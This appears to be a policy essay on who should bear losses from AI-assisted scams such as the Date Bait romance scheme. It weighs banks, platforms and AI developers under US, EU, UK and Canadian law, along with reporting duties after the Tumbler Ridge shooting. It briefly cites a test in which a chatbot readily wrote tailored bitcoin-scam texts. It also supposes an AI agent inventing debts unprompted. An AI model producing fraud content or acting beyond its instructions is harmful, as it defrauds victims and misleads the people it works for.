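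US law makes it hard for victims to test this argument in court. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provides. If an American lost money after clicking on an advert like Date Bait's, the social network could answer that the scammers wrote it. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), however, a federal appeal court held that Section 230 barred users' negligence claim over scam adverts on Facebook but not their claim that Meta had broken its own promises to them.

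Schiffrin and Stiglitz consider Section 230 a mistake. They argue that lawmakers were protecting a young industry with an uncertain future, and that the same companies are now rich enough to pay for better prevention. Congress could change the rule, since it is an ordinary statute. Until then, a victim of an authorised payment scam usually has no claim against the bank under the 1978 Act and faces a strong defence from the platform.

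Banks have also struggled to pass losses on to other companies. In 2024, a federal appeals court dismissed a credit union's suit against the phone company T-Mobile, as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *Sixth Circuit dismisses Michigan First Credit Union's cellphone scam lawsuit* (2024).

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Both sides rely on an idea from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Lawyers call that party the "cheapest cost avoider". The rule gives that party a reason to take precautions, because it must cover the losses it fails to prevent. Open Banker, a newsletter on financial policy, describes Regulation E as broadly following this principle, since a bank can usually prevent account theft better than its customers can. Schiffrin and Stiglitz apply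 it to platforms, especially Meta.

The principle becomes harder to apply when several companies can each prevent part of a loss. Suppose that scammers would take $1,000,000 if no company acted. The platform carrying the adverts can prevent 40% of the loss for $50,000, the bank can prevent 50% for $100,000, and the AI developer can prevent 5% for $20,000. Each percentage applies to the loss that remains after the other companies have acted, and the victims cannot prevent any of it.

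| Who bears the loss | Who has a reason to act | Spending on prevention | Loss left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | Nobody | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Platform alone | Platform | $50,000 | $600,000 | $650,000 |
| Bank alone | Bank | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Bank and platform, half each | Bank and platform | $150,000 | $300,000 | $450,000 |

If only the bank bears the loss, it spends its $100,000 on prevention and cuts the loss to $500,000. The platform could then reduce it by another $200,000 by spending $50,000, but it has no reason to because the bank would get the savings. If only the platform bears the loss, the bank has no reason to spend its $100,000. Holding only the cheapest preventer liable therefore wastes money whenever a second company could also prevent losses cheaply.

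The shares need not be exact. The platform has a reason to act if it bears more than a quarter of the loss, and the bank if it bears more than a third. But splitting the loss among more companies can weaken their incentive to act. If the platform, the bank and the AI developer each bore a third, the bank would spend $100,000 to save $100,000, so it would gain nothing by acting.

Once the bank and platform have both acted, $300,000 of the loss remains. The AI developer's step would prevent 5% of that, or $15,000, but would cost $20,000. If only the bank had acted, the same step would save $25,000 and be worth taking. It would also be worth taking after both had acted if it stopped 7% of the remaining loss. A developer with a list of current victims, as OpenAI had in Date Bait, might stop more than 7% by warning them or their banks.

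The example also assumes that the companies catch different scams. If the bank would have stopped every payment that the platform's checks prevent, the platform's $50,000 would achieve nothing. With partial overlap, the platform should still act as long as it stops more than 10% of what gets past the bank.

The costs in the example leave out false positives. After the platform has acted, the bank's checks save $300,000 for $100,000, but they would do more harm than good if delays and refusals cost honest customers more than $200,000. The example also assumes that the bank and the platform make no private deal, although a bank that bore the whole loss would gain by paying the platform $50,000 to act. Real banks would struggle to arrange this, because each would benefit if another paid.

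Nobody has published figures like these for an actual scam. The Payments Association's data show where victims first met scammers, but not what it would have cost the platform to stop them, so they cannot show that a platform could prevent scams at the lowest cost. Every payment passes through a bank, but that does not show that the bank's costs would be lowest.

### Whether a company should pay without being at fault

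In an earlier Cato article, *Recommendations for a Task Force on Payment Scams*, Singleton (2026) called for coordinated work by banks, phone companies, platforms and police, and warned against scapegoating banks that are not at fault. The scammer took the money, and a bank that followed the customer's instructions did what customers normally want. The same objection applies to blaming a platform that made reasonable checks but missed a well-disguised advert.

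A law could meet this objection by charging only companies that fail to take reasonable precautions. In the invented example, the bank would pay if it did not spend its $100,000 on prevention, and the platform if it did not spend its $50,000. Both would still act, because prevention would cost them less than liability. Victims would bear the remaining $300,000 in losses, which the companies would bear if the law did not require fault. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether companies should insure victims against scams that nobody could have prevented at a reasonable cost.

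Two practical arguments support liability without fault. A victim who lost a few hundred dollars cannot afford to prove that a bank's or platform's checks were inadequate. A company that must reimburse every scam victim also has a reason to invent better checks, while one that pays only for negligence may stop at whatever a court considers reasonable. However, some extra checks will block honest customers.

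The other objection is that refunds make customers careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. *Zelle and the Art of Combating Digital Scams* (2025), from the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, argues that people will be less alert to fraud if banks bear all the risk, and that criminals will exploit easy refunds.

Existing law already accepts some risk that protected customers will be careless. Facciolo, a law professor, notes that the 1978 Act ignores a customer's negligence before an unauthorised transfer, whereas the law on cheques may take it into account. The $50 that the customer can lose works like the excess on an insurance policy, and lawmakers could set a similar amount for deceived payments. Schiffrin and Stiglitz add that it is unreasonable to expect individuals to recognise deepfakes, which are AI-made images or recordings designed to fool them.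 A man who believes he is paying for a date with a real woman is probably not considering whether he could get a refund.

False claims are a more serious problem. A customer could send money to a friend, report a scam and share the refund, and the bank would struggle to tell this from a real case because the payment would look the same. An excess of $50 would do little to discourage someone claiming $10,000. The bank would need other evidence, such as the advert or messages that led to the payment, and contact platforms and AI developers are the companies most likely to hold it.

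## The view that AI developers should share legal liability

Banks and contact platforms argue over who should repay scam victims, but AI developers have mostly stayed out of the dispute. Some legal scholars and consumer groups want developers to share legal liability. They argue that an AI developer earns money from its tool, can foresee that scammers will use it and could make misuse harder, yet scam laws rarely mention developers.

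### What the proposals would change

In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, the law academics Lui and Miglionico call the developers of deepfake software the missing party in the scam supply chain. Singapore's framework for sharing losses from certain phishing scams places duties on banks and telecoms companies, and Australia's 2025 scam law covers banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to act against fraudulent adverts but does not make them directly liable to victims.

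Lui, of Liverpool John Moores University, and Miglionico, of the University of Reading, propose that the scammer, the software developer and the social media platform each bear part of the loss, in proportion to their contribution. Developers and platforms would be liable for negligence if they failed to take adequate steps against misuse. A developer might have to check that people consent before its software copies their faces or voices. Developers and platforms would both need a licence before releasing software, and platforms would have to check that anyone advertising investments was authorised to sell them.

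This scheme would fit Date Bait only loosely. Lui and Miglionico define software developers as those who made the deepfake software, so a company that translated chat messages is a borderline case under their proposal. They also leave out Telegram and WhatsApp because these services are largely unregulated, although the Date Bait scammers did most of their persuading on Telegram.

In *Scamplified*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2025) calls the businesses that a scam depends on the "scam stack." Data brokers help scammers choose targets, and AI companies help them produce text, voices and images. Robocallers, advertising platforms and mass email services deliver the message, and banks, payment platforms and crypto wallets move the money. The last layer is scam-reporting tools, which Winters thinks many companies could improve.

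Winters argues that most AI companies do too little to limit scams, though Winters does not blame them for scams existing. In a test, a chatbot wrote 30 text messages asking for bitcoin, tailored to common American names and cities and naming real hospitals. Winters then easily increased the number to 100. The test shows that the messages took little effort to produce in early 2025, but not whether they would have fooled anyone or whether today's models would write them.

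Winters wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to make more use of its "means and instrumentalities" doctrine. As Winters describes it, the doctrine covers a company that knew or should have known it was supplying the means of fraud, if the harm to consumers was predictable. Winters also wants Congress to remove any protection that generative AI companies have under Section 230 and to let individuals sue under future AI or privacy laws. The report contains no formula for dividing a victim's loss.

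The argument that developers profit from misuse is weaker than the argument that they can foresee it. Winters notes that voice-cloning subscriptions start at about $5 a month, so a developer may earn $5 from a scammer who steals $100,000. But AI developers can hardly say they did not expect fraud, since their usage policies forbid it and their threat reports describe it in detail. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability would give AI companies a reason to test for risks before releasing a model.

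### A negligence claim, stage by stage

Until legislators act, a victim would have to rely on existing law, and the most obvious claim is negligence. For example, an American who lost money to a scheme like Date Bait could sue the AI developer whose model translated the "mentor's" demands and wrote the "receptionist's" flattery. The claim would be strongest on foreseeability and weakest on causation and the type of loss.

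The victim must show that the developer owed him a duty of care. Courts are reluctant to make a business protect strangers from criminals, even when it can foresee the crime. New York's highest court held in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) that gun makers owed no such duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. Lui and Miglionico describe a similar 2025 English ruling, *Santander v CCP Graduate School*. The court accepted that a bank might foresee harm to others once it knew that fraudsters were using an account, but found its relationship with them too distant to create a duty.

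The victim has a stronger claim if the developer knew who he was. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient threatens a particular person must take reasonable care to protect that person. A lawyer could compare OpenAI's position in Date Bait with the therapist's, at least from the moment its investigators read the scammers' reports on their victims. A court might still find that a company knows its chatbot customers far less well than a therapist knows a patient.

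Congress could create the duty directly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms. That duty would help scam victims only if it covered them and let them sue.

The victim must then show breach, meaning that the developer was careless. Translating a flirtatious message is not careless in itself, because honest couples also need translations. The victim would have a better case if the developer ignored the fact that a user had listed "scammer" as their occupation, or left accounts open after finding daily reports on how much to take from each victim. Much depends on what the developer noticed or should have noticed, and how quickly it acted.

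**Cause in fact.** The victim must also prove that he would probably have kept his money if the developer had taken proper care. This is difficult because the scammers could have used another model, ordinary translation software or their own staff. Date Bait's workers spoke Indonesian, the victims' language, so they could have written to the victims without ChatGPT. Translation matters more to a scam such as "Wrong Number", which worked in several languages.

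A developer could cause many losses and still win every case. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people contacted would lose money if the scammers worked without AI, and 30 would if they used it. AI is then responsible for 10 of the 30 losses, so the chance that it caused any one victim's loss is one in three. Courts usually ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the loss, and one in three is not enough. On statistics alone, AI would have to more than double the number of victims before any of them could win. A victim might do better with evidence about his own case, such as a log showing that the model wrote the message that persuaded him, but the developer holds that log.

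A developer sued over a scam will argue that the scammer's deliberate crime breaks the link between the developer's conduct and the victim's loss. US courts often accept this argument, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. If the developer was negligent because it failed to guard against scammers, it cannot easily claim that a scam was unexpected. Its own threat reports would be useful evidence for the victim.

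Under the economic loss rule, many US courts refuse compensation in negligence for purely financial harm unless the parties had a special relationship. English law takes a similar approach. A victim who lost $50,000 by bank transfer, with no physical injury or property damage, could therefore lose a negligence claim even after proving every other element.

### Whether a model that works as intended can be defective

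Another route is product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products. When they introduced it, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that breaks and injures a child (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)).

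The comparison works poorly for scams, because the toy breaks while the translation is accurate. The victim would have to argue that the defect was a missing safeguard, such as a check for many accounts using the same script. Under the bill's main design test, as reproduced on congress.wiki, a claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Proving carelessness would take much the same evidence. The bill also allows a claim that a design was "manifestly unreasonable", but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not expressly define the phrase.

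Financial loss is also an obstacle under product liability law. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Lui and Miglionico argue that it could make producers of deepfake software liable for victims' losses. But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, and according to its preamble, pure economic loss does not trigger liability on its own. A victim deceived into making a bank transfer would therefore probably recover nothing under it.

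The EU has no separate AI liability law because the European Commission withdrew its proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the case for a new one.

A draft US Senate bill from 2026 comes closer to covering scams. According to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, it includes financial harm among the losses an AI developer could be liable for. The bill would also treat a deployer, a business that uses an AI system, as a developer if the deployer intentionally misused the product. Scammers who built a chatbot through an API might count as deployers, and the original developer could then share liability with them if it had also contributed to the harm.

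### General models and tools built for fraud

The legal position is much simpler for someone who builds a tool for scammers. Winters describes FraudGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails and malicious code. It was sold by subscription on the dark web, and its seller claimed more than 3,000 subscribers. Such a seller intends the fraud, so victims don't need to show that the seller overlooked a risk. But the seller is probably as hard to find as the scammers.

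A fraud tool may also depend on a general model. Winters cites LoveGPT, a toolkit that used ChatGPT to write fake dating profiles and reply to targets on apps such as Tinder and Bumble. LoveGPT's maker was plainly at fault. OpenAI was in much the same position as in Date Bait because it had supplied a general service to someone who misused it.

US law on aiding wrongdoing reflects this difference. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting Islamic State supporters use their services. The Court looked for conscious and culpable participation in the attack, and found that offering the same services to everyone was not enough. An AI developer that sells translation to millions of people could make the same defence, but it would be weaker if staff knew about a particular scam and left the scammers' accounts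 open.

Rytr, an AI writing tool, could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. The FTC accused the company of supplying the means of deception, and its 2024 order barred Rytr from selling services that generate reviews. Winters presents the case as a precedent for holding AI companies responsible, but in December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not met the legal requirements. The case is now weak support for the doctrine Winters wants the FTC to expand.

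### Whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes

Section 230 protects an online service from liability only for material that someone else provided, and the law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the material as a provider. If a scammer types "write something romantic" and the model writes three paragraphs of flattery, the AI developer will struggle to argue that the scammer alone provided the text. During arguments in a 2023 Supreme Court case, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated content.

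Translation is a harder case for developer liability. When scammers had ChatGPT translate the finished script for their WhatsApp investment group, the script already contained the lies, so the developer could argue that its model was a neutral tool for someone else's words. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. By that test, a developer has a better defence when its model translates faithfully than when it invents the flattery, though a model could do both in one conversation.

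Congress could settle the matter by passing the exemption that Winters supports. The exemption would remove a defence without creating a claim, so the victim would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have decided, as of late 2026, whether an AI developer must compensate the victim of a customer's scam. The nearest rulings concern other kinds of harm:

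| Case | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Florida) | A 14-year-old user of the Character.AI chatbot app died by suicide | In 2025 the judge let negligence and product liability claims proceed; the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement | OpenAI won in 2025 |
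| Injunction against Google (Munich, 2026) | An AI-generated search summary contained false claims, including about scams and dubious companies | The court treated the summary as Google's own content; Google said it would challenge the ruling |

*Garcia* is the most encouraging of these for scam victims. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites it as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character.AI's alleged wrongdoing, which kept a company further up the supply chain in the case at that stage. But the boy used the chatbot himself, whereas a scam victim may never know that an AI model was involved. The case also settled before an appeal court could review the judge's reasoning.

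The radio host in *Walters* was closer to a scam victim's position, as an outsider harmed by what ChatGPT told somebody else. However, the journalist who received ChatGPT's accusation against him realised it was false and did not publish it. The court found neither negligence nor recoverable damage, so the case offers little guidance on a victim who believed the model's words and paid. The Munich court's view that generated text is the company's own could help victims in Germany, but the ruling was a temporary injunction.

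A California suit filed in December 2025 also involves a user who harmed somebody else. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her, accuses OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a defective product, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. A scam victim would have a harder argument, since scammers have usually decided to steal before they use a chatbot.

### When every contribution looks small

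Each company in Date Bait could say that it played only a small part. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government officials who each contribute to a decision that nobody fully controls. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) apply the idea to AI systems that act with little supervision, arguing that responsibility, control and knowledge are spread so widely that no participant has a complete view of the result.

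Lui and Miglionico give an example from June 2024, when scammers took $50,000 in cryptocurrency in two hours with a fake video of Elon Musk. They renamed popular YouTube channels to look like Tesla's, broadcast the video as a livestream and used a QR code to move viewers to their phones. The convincing video was only one part of the scam, so it is hard to say how much of the $50,000 loss was caused by the software used to make it.

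A company that contributes little to a scam can still have a large effect on it. If a scam needs an advert, a messenger and a bank account, and the scammers cannot replace any of them, each company could have prevented the entire loss, so dividing responsibility into thirds would understate what each could have done. A company has less effect when scammers can easily replace it, as software like CloudSeven could let them do with AI models. If a scammer blocked by one developer can switch to another, neither developer's carelessness alone makes a difference, although the scam needs at least one of them to be careless.

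Courts can deal with this by asking whether a company's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if the harm might have happened without it. Lui and Miglionico also discuss a proposal by the legal scholar Omri Ben-Shahar to base a party's share of liability on a score for how safely it usually behaves. This approach could reward an AI developer for consistently good safeguards, but somebody would have to design the score, and a good average could hide a serious failure in one case.

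### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose that a court overcomes all these difficulties in a case where the victim lost $100,000. It assigns 70% of the fault to the scammer, 15% to the platform that carried the advert, 10% to the bank and 5% to the AI developer. Nobody can find the scammer. What the victim receives depends on the rule for dividing liability:

| Rule | Platform pays | Bank pays | AI developer pays | Victim still loses |
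|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | $15,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $70,000 |
| Joint liability: the victim collects everything from the AI developer, which recovers the other companies' shares | $15,000 | $10,000 | $75,000 | $0 |
| The companies divide the scammer's share in proportion to their own fault | $50,000 | $33,333 | $16,667 | $0 |

Under separate shares, no company pays for more than its own fault, but the victim recovers only $30,000. The victim receives less as the court puts more blame on the missing scammer, so a careless company can benefit from emphasizing how wicked the scammer was. Lui and Miglionico acknowledge that anonymous scammers are hard to pursue, and a proportionate scheme like theirs would have this result unless it included a rule for missing scammers.

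Joint liability protects the victim, who can demand the full $100,000 from any one company and leave it to recover what it can from the others. But a developer with 5% of the fault could end up paying 75% of the loss. Victims would tend to sue the richest company, whatever its part in the scam, and developers might respond by refusing harmless requests for romantic messages or translations. Many US states have restricted joint liability for reasons like these, and some apply it only to defendants above a threshold such as 50% of the fault, which none of the three companies here would reach.

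Dividing the scammer's share among the companies is a compromise, but it still makes them pay for someone else's crime. It can also be harsh if only one company can be made to pay. If Section 230 protected the platform and the bank owed nothing because the customer authorised the payment, the AI developer would have to pay the whole $100,000. If each company were liable only for its own share, the developer would pay $5,000, which might not cover the victim's legal costs.

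The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, offers some support for making the companies cover the scammer's share. It says that someone liable for failing to protect a person from a specific intentional wrong should also be liable for the wrongdoer's share. This makes sense for a bank that ignored an obvious scam, because its duty was meant to prevent such thefts. Applying the rule to an AI developer assumes that the developer had such a duty, which is the hardest part of the victim's case.

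A model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each party's final share based on its actual contribution. The institute's separate bill on strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, covers only catastrophic harm, so it would not help the victim of an ordinary scam.

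### Whether the SAFE AI Act would reach scams

Two proposals before Congress in late 2026 would make it easier for outsiders to hold AI developers liable, but both focus on what AI systems do by themselves. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would clarify developers' liability when their AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, cause harm. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

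The SAFE AI Act's clause would probably not cover most of Date Bait. When a scammer asked for a flattering message or a translation, ChatGPT produced what the scammer intended, and a person then sent it to the victim. The clause would better fit a case where, for example, a business uses an AI agent to collect overdue bills and the agent starts inventing debts without being told to.

The victim's lawyer could reply that the developer never intended its model to help with fraud. This argument would be most plausible for Date Bait's automated chatbots, which spoke to victims directly through the API. But if "unintended" covered everything a developer disapproved of, the clause would apply to nearly every misuse of a model. If the sponsors want to cover deliberate misuse by customers, they should say so in the bill and state what precautions a developer must take to avoid liability.

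## The view that AI developers should be required to report misuse

Supporters of a reporting duty want the law to make AI developers report misuse while someone can still prevent the harm, because even a successful lawsuit would come after the victim had lost the money. A ban closes the scammer's account with the developer, but it doesn't warn the victim or tell the messaging service and the bank what their customer is doing. After OpenAI banned the Date Bait accounts, the scammers could have kept writing to the men on their list by hand.

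Supporters also doubt that companies will keep reporting voluntarily once it becomes burdensome. Reporting takes staff time, draws attention to misuse of the company's own product and may upset customers who value privacy. A company can cut back unnoticed because outsiders don't know what it could have reported. Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, argues that as long as companies set their own thresholds and face no consequences for getting them wrong, "institutional incentives will continue to ...".

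The record of AI developers' other voluntary promises gives some support to this view. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies in which 12 companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. It found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions. Because these policies concern catastrophic risks, they are only indirect evidence about scams.

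Child protection offers a more direct test of whether a legal duty increases reporting. US online services have long had to report child sexual abuse material, but reporting child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children was voluntary until the REPORT Act made it compulsory in 2024. According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, enticement reports rose by 158% in 2025 and trafficking reports by 323%. NCMEC attributes the trafficking increase to the new law, though some of the rise in both categories may reflect more crime. Companies probably knew of many cases that they did not report before the law changed.

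### Three older duties

US law already makes some companies and professionals report what they learn about a customer or patient:

| | Online services (18 U.S.C. 2258A) | Banks (suspicious activity reports) | Therapists in California (the *Tarasoff* duty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material, online enticement or child sex trafficking | Knowledge, suspicion or reason to suspect that transactions totalling at least $5,000 involve crime | A patient's serious threat of physical violence against an identifiable person |
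| Recipient | NCMEC, which passes reports to the police | FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau | The threatened person and the police |
| Protection for the reporter | Immunity from most claims over the report, but not for intentional or reckless misconduct | Immunity from civil claims over the report | Immunity for a therapist who makes reasonable efforts to tell both |
| Known failing | Many reports lack the details police need | Banks file too much to be safe | Violence is hard to predict, and patients may stop confiding |

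In a scheme like Date Bait, the demand of about $1,220 falls well below the $5,000 reporting threshold, so the bank would have to connect several payments before it had to report.

### Why a million AI reports were of little use

AI companies already report under child protection law, and the results show that a reporting duty can produce many reports with little useful information. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which 1.5 million had some connection to generative AI. Amazon AI Services submitted more than 1.1 million of those after scanning possible training data, and they contained no information about offenders or victims that investigators could act on.

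NCMEC told Amazon that the reports were "inactionable", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon replied that it did not have the necessary data because of how it had sourced the material. Its staff later checked the files. According to its 2025 transparency report, Amazon confirmed only 4,376 of 1,098,047 images and videos, so 99.60% were false positives. It retracted the rest and gave NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed ones, so some of the missing detail was obtainable.

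Without Amazon's submissions, roughly 400,000 AI-related reports remain. More than 182,000 involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. In a separate breakdown, NCMEC counted over 200,000 that lacked enough information to show how the offender had used AI. The reporting form adds to the confusion because, as Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, companies mean different things when they tick its "Generative AI" checkbox.

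Reports often lack basic details. NCMEC could not work out where the offence took place in more than half of the 2025 reports from each of 12 companies, including the AI firms Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. The dating app Grindr made 111,334 reports that year, and the share with a location fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% (The Washington Times, 2026). The statute largely lets companies decide what to include, so Grindr could meet its duty to report with very little information. NCMEC saw significant improvement from Amazon, Grindr and xAI in early 2026, which suggests that criticism from NCMEC and Congress can help even where the law does not require more detail.

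Another weakness is that the law requires online services to report what they know about but not to look for it. A fraud law modelled on it would have covered Date Bait, because OpenAI's investigators had read the scammers' daily reports. An AI developer that never investigated its users would not have had to report anything, so the burden would fall most heavily on the companies that search hardest.

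### What banks and therapists show

US law requires banks to monitor transactions for suspicious activity as well as report it, so they cannot avoid reporting by not looking. Instead, they report too much. A bank risks a penalty if it misses a suspicious customer but is immune from liability if it reports an innocent one, so it has good reason to file whenever it is unsure. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, found that the police followed up a median of about 4% of its members' reports. The other reports can still be useful because investigators can search the database years later, but that is too slow to help someone who is about to send money to a fraudster.

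Banks must also keep these reports secret from the people involved. This stops criminals from learning that they are under suspicion, but it also means that a report does not warn the victim. The bank can still tell its customer that a payment looks like a scam, as long as it does not reveal the report. Applying the same duty to AI developers would therefore inform the government but would not warn the men in Date Bait.

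*Tarasoff* arose because a threat was reported to the police but not to the victim. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her. The duty the court established may require a therapist to warn the person in danger directly.

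The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states in a 2014 study and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims raised homicides by about 5%. Edwards suggested that therapists might avoid dangerous patients, or that patients might stop talking about violence. The figure is uncertain because it comes from one study of a rare crime. Scammers might react similarly to a reporting duty by moving to AI models that nobody monitors. That would be less of a loss than a patient leaving therapy, because a therapist may talk a patient out of violence, whereas staying on ChatGPT would not make a scammer give up scamming.

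### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, brought wide attention to reporting duties for AI developers. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Giansante describes the flagged conversations as scenarios involving gun violence.

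O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They banned it for breaking OpenAI's rules but did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was the company's threshold for telling the police.

OpenAI employees disagreed about the decision. About a dozen reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI. OpenAI argued that referring users to the police too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm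 police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered her second account only after the public learned her name.

O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help OpenAI assess difficult cases, and that the company may refer a user to police even if the user has not mentioned a target, means or time. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. O'Leary said the company would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria.

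Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police might have visited and left, as they did with Poddar. The case is stronger evidence about leaving the decision to companies, because OpenAI judged the same account in opposite ways under its old and new criteria, and no outsider had a say in either. A defender of the voluntary system could answer that OpenAI rewrote its criteria faster than a legislature could have, and had begun to do so before the shooting. But it had not gone back to this account. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Solomon asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year.

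Victims' families have sued OpenAI. The Government of British Columbia (2026) supports their claims and is considering its own legal action over what its attorney general calls a failure to report "explicit, flagged threats". This description is much stronger than O'Leary's, and a court may have to decide which is fairer.

### Canada's bill stops short of a duty to report

Canada's justice minister threatened new legislation after the first meeting with OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. In June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers large social media services and AI chatbots. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available.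 DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

The crisis rule sends the user to a helpline but does not require the company to tell the police. Instead, each company would have to publish a digital safety plan. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms writes in the Epoch Times that the plan must disclose the company's criteria and processes, if any exist, for escalating threats to the RCMP. On that reading, a company with no process could simply say so. Neilson, however, expects fear of fines of up to 3% of global revenue to push companies to send the police many harmless conversations.

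The bill would have made OpenAI's threshold public in June 2025, and ministers could have objected to it before anyone died. But the bill itself would not have changed the threshold, and a conversation that only described violent scenarios might not have triggered the crisis rule. The bill's seven kinds of harmful content do not include fraud, and it excludes private messaging, so it would mostly not cover Date Bait.

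C-34 is not yet law. On 5 December 2026, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had one day of testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition MP who cited government estimates that the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to begin work.

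### What AI laws make developers report

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents. They set the bar far above an ordinary scam:

| Law | What developers must report | To whom, and how fast | Would Date Bait count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | Probably not |
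| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as catastrophic harm, or injuries after a developer loses control of a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same incidents as California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | No |

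The EU's definition comes closest. It covers incidents to which an AI system leads "directly or indirectly", and a lawyer could argue that stolen savings are harm to property. A regulator would still have to treat losses of a few hundred dollars each as "serious", or add them together. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, but these don't normally include a general chatbot that translates messages. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents. The voluntary code that accompanies the Act calls for more prevention, but it focuses mainly on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

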